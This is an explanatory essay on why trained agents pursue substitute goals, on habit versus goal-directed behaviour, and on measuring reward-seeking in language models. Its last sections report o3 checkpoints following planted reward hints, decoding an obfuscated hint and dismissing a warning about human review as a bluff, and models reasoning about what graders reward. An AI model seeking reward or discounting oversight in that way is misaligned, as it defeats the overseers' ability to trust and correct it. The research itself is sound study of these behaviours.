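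The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A mouse that planned the shortest route to the cheese wouldn't need the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, that the situation determines which one it pursues, and that cheese attracts the network more when the cheese is visibly close. They are more confident that path length affects the network's choice than that straight-line distance does.

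They then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, which roughly match the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values appeared where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. With values from a maze whose cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.

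They could also redirect the mouse by setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse then often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

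The edits show that the represented position of the cheese helps to cause the mouse's choices. They don't show that the mouse values cheese, because an edit may change where the network detects cheese and leave its aims as they were. In fact, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activity that cheese normally produces often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A mouse that turned towards cheese by habit would be just as easy to redirect. (Even the description "cheese" is a choice, since philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent one feature and not another that always comes with it.)

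Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, did something similar with π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They left the text alone but replaced the model's internal features for one goal word with those for another. In 15 of 20 simulated runs, the robot carried out the other task. Edits to the goal word stopped working after layer 2 when they changed which object to use, and after layer 6 when they changed its location. Edits that also covered the camera images worked up to layer 13, presumably because information about the goal had spread there from the word. Here too, the edit may have changed which instruction the model was acting on, not what it valued.

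An agent may also respond to a feature that has no simple name. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that receive a description of the goal as input. During training, they went to the nearest region that they represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When the researchers altered the representations of one patch of floor, the agent often made a detour into it on its way to the goal. Similarly, a rider might seek out whatever its network represents as similar to the moments before a reward, which need not match any of the four features in the table.

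### What decides which feature wins

Running right works less well if the coin is sometimes away from the right end during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

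Other tasks need more variety in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built new versions of the maze experiments and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute called for different behavior. Agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% when the cheese was usually in a corner, but only about 1% when it was usually on a dish.

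They also proved that training can still produce a policy that pursues the substitute when only a small share of levels separate the two goals. Suppose the return in every level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy is within α of the best possible return, it can stop at this one. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a related lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

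Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more on levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner task, all their regret-based methods worked when only 1 in 100 of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which calculated the best possible return exactly, worked even when only 1 in 100,000 did. But designers usually have to estimate that return. In a harder task with keys and chests, the same method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training.

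If no training level separates two features, the agent's goal depends on which one the network learns more readily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour matters more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Shape generally had more influence than colour, but it depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly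 went for red things. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. The two teams got different results even though both trained image-processing networks with PPO, so there is no simple rule even for similar agents.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the calculation. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were right. Agents that ranked objects by desirability would choose in this orderly way, but so would agents that simply turned towards whatever looked most like their training object.

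Earlier training also mattered. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. Brown and Young explain such effects with a model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed target. In a simplified version, the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamonds a value of 2 each. When training moves on to a red cross, red already contributes 2, so red and crosses split the remaining 2 equally. Red ends at 3 and crosses at 1, while diamonds stay at 2. An agent trained only on red crosses would have valued crosses at 2.

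The full model correctly predicted the direction of the agents' preferences in 87.71% of cases. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%. Brown and Young tested one type of network on one kind of task and trained each agent only once, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings. But if the same thing happens on the ring, a rider that first earned rewards for facing the marker might keep valuing that, and decreases in distance would gain less value than they would for a new rider.

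### What behaviour can and cannot identify

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function by looking for one that the agent's choices would maximise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much such methods could learn from unlimited data. They sorted reward functions into groups whose members would all produce the same data. Even unlimited data can identify only the group that contains the true reward function, so the reward function is *partially identifiable*.

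Potential-based shaping turns one member of a group into another when the data are an agent's best choices. On the ring, it can turn a reward for getting nearer into a reward for getting further away. These two reward functions produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.99:

| Move | Reward for getting nearer | Reward for getting further away |
|---|---|---|
| First move away | 0 | 0.98 |
| Second move away | 0 | 0.98 |
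| First move nearer | 1 | 0 |
| Second move nearer | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving for the goal | 11 | 11 |

The potentials that turn the first function into the second are 0 at the exit, 0.99, 1.99 and 1 at the next three positions, and 0 at the goal. With either function, circling has a value of 49.5 and leaving has a value of 11. The rider has to move away before it can get nearer again, and a reward of 0.98 now has the same discounted value as a reward of 1 two steps later. A rider that liked approaching the goal and a rider that liked retreating from it would therefore both circle forever.

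They would behave differently on another track. Suppose someone adds a one-way road that starts at distance 3 and leads away from the goal forever. A rider that values each move away at 0.98 would take it, because the road is worth 98 and staying on the ring is worth only 48.5. The approach rider would stay on the ring. Langosco and colleagues point out that ambiguity like this, which further experiments could resolve, is the kind that can lead to goal misgeneralization. Other differences never show up in behaviour, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged in every environment.

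Skalse and colleagues also show that behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards for events that can't happen. An observer could watch the rider circle forever and not learn how much it would value a jump straight from the ring to a place it can't reach. Any reward function in the group is enough to find a good policy for the same ring, but predicting what the rider will do on a new road may require the right one.

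Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the rewards that fit the choices equally well, and it is the same as the formula for potential-based shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that, when the environment and discount factor are known, this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. Both assume that the person or agent is maximising some reward, at least approximately. Applied to a habit rider, the method would still produce a reward function, even though the rider wasn't pursuing anything.

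### When the reward function treats a means as an end

An approach reward treats progress as an end, though the designer wants it only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can turn out very badly, even when the reward for the means is small.

Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward of M. In each state, the agent chooses to move or stay. From the common state, an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means. From there it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

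Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. The agent waits in the common state for 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the means and one at the goal, so a full round takes 102 steps. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or 0.97 per step. Now the designer raises the reward for the means from −1 to M/20, which is 5, and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

| Policy | True average reward | Average under the designer's reward |
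|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the designer's reward is to stay at the means forever. Its true average is −1, which is the worst possible and worse than never leaving the common state. Making the goal more valuable doesn't help if the reward for the means stays at M/20, because staying at the means is then better under the designer's reward for any M, as long as the average wait in the common state is more than 19 steps.

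Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment, using reward functions that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the reward expected to follow it. If M is large enough and ε small enough, even a small weight on value makes staying at the means the best policy. They have proved this only for the three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in a high-value but unrewarding state.

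Designers can cause this mixture by adding shaping rewards, though potential-based shaping is safe because the agent gains by arriving at the means but gets nothing extra for staying there. The mixture can also arise when a system learns a reward function from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. People tend to prefer a piece that ends in a promising position, but the usual method assumes that they care only about the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method then learns the value of each state as if it were its reward.

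Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about which policy scores best, so it doesn't show what an agent with that policy values. As on the ring, the same behaviour could come from an interest in the signal, an interest in the feature or a habit. The phrase "treating means as ends" in the title describes the designer's reward function, which rewards the means as if it were an end, but an agent trained on it may have no ends.

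The reverse can also happen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It acted as if keys were worth having in themselves, although they had been only a means to reward.

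The game displayed the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. An agent that moved towards anything that looked like a key would behave this way, whereas one that wanted keys and understood the display would know that it already had them.

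## Can a looping agent have a habit and no end?

The agent that kept trying to reach the pictures of its own keys may have had only a habit. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food, which could be pressing to get the food or only because the lever is there. They normally test this by spoiling the food and seeing whether the rat still presses.

### Spoiling the reward

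Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on the outcome the animal expects and how much the animal currently values that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of the animal research, adds that animals apparently hold the goal in memory when they perform goal-directed actions but not when they act from habit.

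Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. When both groups could press the lever again, but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group in two experiments. This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*.

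Both groups acquired an aversion, so the unpleasantness of the procedure can't explain the difference. Withholding the food during the test also matters, because if presses had brought spoiled food, the rats could have learned from this that pressing had bad results, and even a habit would have weakened. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that pressing brings this food with its knowledge that the food is now bad.

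Experimenters can also devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of access to a flavour before each test. On one test day it was the flavour they had earned in training, and on another it was a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour.

Longer training can remove this sensitivity. Christopher Adams discovered the effect, and many later experiments replicated it, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as much as before. But rats that learn two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive even after extensive training.

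Long practice doesn't always produce a habit, even with a single reward. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to work for alcohol pressed less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sugar, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. The size of the effect did not change significantly between the two tests, and individual rats changed in both directions. The evidence that long practice creates habits is even weaker in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) note in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that five attempts to create habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining them all failed. So a million laps don't prove that a circling rider has a habit, though it may have one.

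### Stored values and searched values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, matched the two kinds of behaviour to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner, such as the Sarsa rider, stores only a forecast of reward for each action. The forecast for pressing the lever doesn't record that the reward is food, so spoiling the food leaves the forecast unchanged. A model-based learner, such as MuZero, searches through the possible consequences of its actions each time it chooses. If the food has become worthless, the learner treats pressing the lever for it as worthless too the next time it chooses.

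Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has both a system that searches ahead and one that stores values, and that it relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training this is the search, because it can immediately use a single experience to revise the value of every action that could lead to it, while stored values pass the same information back one step at a time. But each step of a search adds some error, and looking up a stored value adds almost none. With enough practice, the stored value becomes more reliable for actions several steps away from the reward. When there are two actions and two foods, the same experience is spread over more stored values, so the search remains more reliable for longer.

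Brain injuries fit this picture, since each system can apparently take over when the other is missing. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

Later work has made the match less clear. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave people a decision task with several steps that could distinguish model-based from model-free influences on their choices. They expected a signal in the ventral striatum, another part of the brain, to reflect only model-free predictions, but it mixed both kinds in the same proportions as people's choices did. This counts against a separate model-free learner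 in that part of the brain, but not against the distinction between the two methods of calculation.

Other critics doubt that habits involve stored values at all. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a continuing dispute between value-based and value-free accounts. On the value-free account, a habit is an association between a situation and a response that grows stronger each time the response occurs. If the designer stopped all rewards on the ring but left learning on, a rider with stored values would slowly lower its forecast for circling and eventually leave, while a rider whose habit depended only on repetition would become more settled with every unrewarded lap. The policy-gradient rider fits neither account exactly, because it stores the strength of a response rather than a forecast, but reward determines how much each repetition adds to that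 strength.

### A bonus of 1,000

At γ = 0.99, the rider on the ring circles because circling is worth 49.5 and leaving is worth 11. If the designer raises the bonus for reaching the goal from 10 to 1,000, leaving is worth 1,001, about 20 times as much as circling.

As in the rat experiment, the rider must learn of the change without practising the choice being tested. The designer could put the rider on a separate road on the far side of the goal, let it ride in and collect the new bonus a few times, then switch off learning and return the rider to the ring. A planner that pursues reward now knows that arriving brings 1,000, and it already knew that leaving the ring leads to the goal, so it leaves the first time it reaches the exit. A rider with a table of stored values has changed only its entries for the far road. Its entries at the exit are still 49.5 for circling and 11 for leaving,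 so it keeps circling.

Switching learning back on doesn't necessarily help. Circling earns as much as it ever did, so its entry is still correct and further laps leave it unchanged. A rider that always chooses the higher entry will never find out that leaving has become better. Suppose instead that it learns by Q-learning and picks at random between circling and leaving on one visit in ten. It will then first leave, on average, at its 20th visit to the exit. With a step size of 0.1, that one departure raises the entry for leaving from 11 to 110, above the 49.5 for circling, so the rider normally leaves from the next run on.

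A neural network could pass this test without planning. If the far road looks much like the exit, the network may use the same weights in both places, and training on one will raise the value of moving towards the goal in the other. A version of Adams and Dickinson's control group would help to detect this. The designer trains a second copy of the rider on a similar road to a different landmark that the rider can't reach from the ring, and gives the 1,000 bonus there. A planner has no reason to leave the ring for that bonus, but a network that only generalises between roads might leave anyway.

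A rider can also fail the test without having a habit. An approach rider may understand the new bonus and still keep circling for the approaches, as in test (a). Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing how much the rat valued the food. The designer has changed only the reward signal, which matters only to a rider that cares about reward, either for its own sake or as a guide to something else.

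It is hard to see how anyone could give a rider an aversion to approaches. But the designer can move the goal marker to the centre of the ring, as in test (b), so that circling no longer produces them. If the rider notices this and still circles, it isn't circling for the approaches. A rider that keeps circling through both changes probably has a habit, unless it pursues some other outcome that neither change affected.

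### Does a stored value value anything?

One could argue that the rider with the table does value circling, because it has a higher number for circling and acts on it. The number's history also supports this view, since it came from rewards and, while learning continues, experience can correct it when the rewards change. Over thousands of runs, the rider and its training procedure together behave much like something that pursues reward.

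At the moment of choice, however, the number only ranks two actions. Daw and colleagues describe stored values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves", which is why devaluation doesn't affect them. The frozen rider would behave the same if someone added 1,000 to both entries at the exit, or if they deleted the numbers and kept only the choices. A look-up table with one line for each position would be enough:

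| Position | Move |
|---|---|
| Distance 1 (the exit) | Stay on the ring and move away |
| Distance 2, on the way out | Move away |
| Distance 3 | Move nearer |
| Distance 2, on the way back | Move nearer |

(The labels are for the reader. The rider needs only to tell the four places apart and to have a turn of the handlebars for each.)

These four lines reproduce the loop exactly and for ever. They contain no reward, no estimate of distance and no representation of anything that circling brings about, so an experimenter has no outcome to spoil. If this rider has no end, it is hard to see how the frozen rider with stored values could have one, since it makes the same choice in every situation either of them will meet. At most, it has a preference between actions, with no outcome for the sake of which it prefers one of them. (Whether such a preference could still count as a desire depends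 on one's theory of desire.)

### Plans in networks trained without a model

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that model-free training can produce more than tables like these, so the training method isn't enough to show that a looping agent has a habit. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve, and thinking ahead helps.

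*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a DRC, a type of network that has an internal memory and runs its layers several times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. In training, the network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, and −0.1 for every step. The reward of 1 is a shaping reward, and the matching penalty keeps the network from gaining net reward by repeatedly pushing one box on and off a target, the kind of loop the first bicycle reward allowed.

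Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained simple probes on the network's internal activity at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and the other predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the information came from the network and not from the probes' own processing of the board.

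Combined over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate with each round of internal computation.

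They then altered the plans. In specially designed levels with a short and a long route, they changed the network's activity so that it represented the player, or a box, as never using the short route and as setting off along the long one. They did this in one layer at a time and compared the results with changes of similar size in random directions. These are the shares of levels in which the network solved the puzzle by the long route:

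| Layer altered | Player's route, planned change | Player's route, random change | Box's route, planned change | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested the same kind of representation on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan for a box changed what the network did in 49.3% of cases on average. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

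In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network constructs its plans. They found that certain grids of numbers inside the network, which they call path channels, represent movement in particular directions. When they erased the memory held in the 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The connections between path channels encode where a move in each direction leads, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and cancel it, and when two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

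The 2024 study found no mechanism for comparing rival plans, though its team had little confidence in that negative result. The later study found one, but it isn't a straightforward comparison of expected reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, yet the activity along a route doesn't decrease with the route's length. The network tends to take shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. So even a planner's internal values may not match the rewards it was trained on.

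These results refute the claim that model-free training yields only habits, but they don't show how common such planning is. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but say that nobody knows whether an ordinary agent will learn to plan in an ordinary environment. There is little reason for a network to learn to plan on the ring, where four turns are enough. The Sokoban network, by contrast, trained on 900,000 levels and couldn't have managed by learning a separate response for each position.

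The results also don't show that the network would pass a devaluation test. Goal-directed action requires both knowing where an action leads and being sensitive to what the outcome is now worth. The network represents where its moves lead, and it changes its route when a wall is in the way. But it sees only the board, so the designer would have no way to tell it that one of the four targets no longer counted. The experiments show that it is flexible about how to get a box to a target, but not whether it could stop pursuing a target that had lost its value.

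### When a planner goes in circles

The Sokoban network also loops. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels in which the player returned to its starting point without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward and the cycles don't advance the puzzle, so an observer might take them for a useless habit.

The cycles give the network time to plan. Most begin in the first five steps of a level, when its plans are still poor. On hard levels, plans grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and by 1.37 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps as it had after the cycle, in at least 60% of levels. New versions trained with a smaller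 penalty for standing still than for moving replaced many of their cycles with waiting.

Unlike the bicycle's loop, this one has a function, but a function isn't the same as an end. The network might pace because it predicts that pacing will improve its plan, or it might have learned to pace whenever its plan is incomplete, as a habit that happens to help. The experiments fit both possibilities. When a level has become impossible to solve and more planning can't help, the network also walks in cycles until time runs out. This looks more like a habit, though an agent with nothing left to gain might do the same.

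### What would show that a loop is only a habit

Failing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent has no end. Schulz and Scheuber give two explanations for why a person or machine might keep working for a worthless outcome. In the first, the agent's record of which action earns which outcome is weak or missing. In the second, the record is intact, but a direct connection from the situation to the response is strong enough to override it. Only the first fits an agent with a habit and no end. In the second case, the agent may well have an end that its habit prevents it from pursuing. Similarly, the grid-crossing language models in *Represented but Not Used* often made a poor move while their internal states encoded a better one.

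Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment, which they haven't run, to test whether a habit is overriding an agent's knowledge of outcomes or the agent lacks that knowledge. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time, make the outcome worthless in a separate phase, and test both without feedback. They would also check whether the agents know which response earns which outcome, and switch off the pathway from cue to response. If a habit is overriding knowledge, the agent should keep responding for the worthless outcome only after long training, still know the outcomes, and become sensitive to their value again once the pathway is off. If the knowledge is missing, brief and long training should give similar results, and switching off the pathway shouldn't help. Switching it off is possible only in a network where someone can tell it apart from the pathway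 that uses knowledge of outcomes.

A convincing case that the circling rider has only a habit would need several results together. The rider would have to keep circling the first time it rode after the designer changed the rewards, and again after the designer made circling no longer produce approaches, even though it could detect both changes. Researchers would also have to find that the rider has no internal representation of an outcome that, when altered, changes its turns. These are all negative results, so a positive one would help too. If the designer made another place on the ring look like the exit, a rider acting from habit should make its exit turn there, even if that turn brings no reward and no approach.

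Many riders will probably give mixed results. The same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both at once, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes about people. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which a person or machine simulates the future to a limited depth and relies on stored values beyond that. MuZero's search also ends each simulated line with a learned value.

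Suppose the rider plans one move ahead in this way. If it learns that the arrival bonus is now 1,000, it leaves the ring at once, because arrival is only one move from the exit. If the bonus stays at 10 and the rider learns that approaches no longer earn anything, circling is worth nothing, but the rider still circles. It sees one unrewarded move followed by a position with a stored value of 50, or 49.5 after discounting, which is more than the 10 it would get by leaving. To discover its mistake, it would have to look 160 moves ahead, or 40 laps, before discounting brought the stored value below 10. The rider therefore counts as goal-directed when the test changes the arrival bonus and as habitual when the test removes the reward for approaches.

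Planning can also change the stored values. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses the possibility that the model-based system trains the model-free one by feeding it examples. A rider built like this could learn of the new bonus, spend the night updating its stored values from imagined departures, and leave the ring on its first visit to the exit the next morning. It would pass the devaluation test without planning at the exit. To detect the habit, the designer would have to test the rider before it could rehearse.

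## What have tests on language models found?

The language models in these tests wrote an answer or worked through a task, and a grader scored the result, often by running tests on the model's code. None of them learned from rewards for progress around a loop, so we can't infer directly from these results what a looping rider values.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. A model that writes working code and scores well may be pursuing the score or the working code, or it may be repeating routines that scored well in the past. Telling a language model about a change is much easier than telling Randløv's balancing agent, because an experimenter can do it in words. Most experiments on language models are versions of test (a), in which the rider learns that a different action is now rewarded.

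### A hint about the reward

The easiest way to tell a model what earns reward is to put it in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the user asks for, say, an even number, but a stray line next to the request suggests that an odd number will earn the reward. The experimenters ran this test on three versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Two were checkpoints (copies saved during training) from early and late in a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. The third was the released model, which had also had safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two, however the experimenters worded the instructions.

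The model followed hints about a "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but it ignored hints about a "cost" or a "loss", so it wasn't simply doing whatever a conspicuous line suggested. When the experimenters wrote the hint in a programming language notorious for being unreadable, the checkpoint from late in training decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning if it did, and in some of those cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

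However, a model may treat such an odd prompt as a puzzle about what its writer really wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples of models that recognised such prompts as tests. One model chose the user's preference over the grader's and explained that graders would reward it for siding with the user. Another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership instead. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would have counted both models as loyal to people, though at least one was considering what graders would reward.

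### Why one belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. They then trained the model under test to predict these documents, without rewarding it. The test prompt contains only a task, so the model has to recall what it learned about the grader without being reminded.

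Most of the preferences concerned coding style choices where neither option is better, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so that the model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about.

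If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may want the grader's approval. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, since graders usually reward what users want, and be writing them for the users' sake. Test (a) had the same weakness on the ring, where a rider that treated reward as a guide to its designer's wishes would also switch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, mentions a third possibility, that thousands of documents about comprehensions simply bring comprehensions to mind.

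The team ran into this problem in its early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law and adopted comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the team could not tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please. The team calls this *belief transfer*.

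The researchers solved this by making the grader's and users' preferences conflict and training two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other reads the reverse.

| What the model follows | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap in comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
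| The users | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Its own style | No change | No change | Zero |

The measure is the difference between the two copies. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions,

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

If one copy of a model uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the other in 40%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A general liking for comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out. Any effect of having read about comprehensions also largely cancels out, because both copies read about both styles. Concern for the users can no longer explain why a model follows the grader, since the model has read that users want the opposite.

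When the team averages over several styles, it measures the gap in log-odds, because a style that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to rise. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 93%. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half for each of two authorities, with equal amounts of text for both. The authorities are drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The team included EU law as a control because it expected the law to matter little to a model writing code.

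In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an earlier Anthropic project, Marks and colleagues used documents of this kind to teach a model about the supposed preferences of reward models, which are models that act as graders. The model then behaved in line with those preferences, even ones its training had never rewarded it for satisfying. Separate habits can't easily explain that, since the model couldn't have formed a habit for a preference it had never acted on. But the team set out to build a model that tries to please its grader, so the result shows that a language model can acquire this general tendency, not that ordinary training produces it.

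### Checking the measure on models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues built three models with known targets to check that their measure didn't always identify the grader as the target. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and trained three versions on examples of pleasing the grader, users, and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. When asked directly whom they tried to please, the three versions named their own target 99%, 82% and 94% of the time.

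On a set of short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three versions. The version trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points when its grader and its users disagreed about comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the measure identified the right target for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

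The team attributes the result to that version of the model rather than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. The gaps did move towards users compared with the original model. This explanation is reasonable, but the team arrived at it after seeing the result, and the documents about the grader may still be somewhat more persuasive than the others. Such a bias would distort a comparison between two versions of the same model much less than it would distort a single measurement, because both versions would have been given the same documents. Changes from one version to another are therefore more trustworthy than the level measured in any one version.

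The three versions are also easy cases. They learned their preferences from a modest number of examples, which probably taught them surface patterns. The team warns that preferences formed during long reinforcement learning may look different.

### Siding with the grader as training goes on

The team then applied the measure to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused part of o3's training, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets posed a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team looked only at the style of the code.

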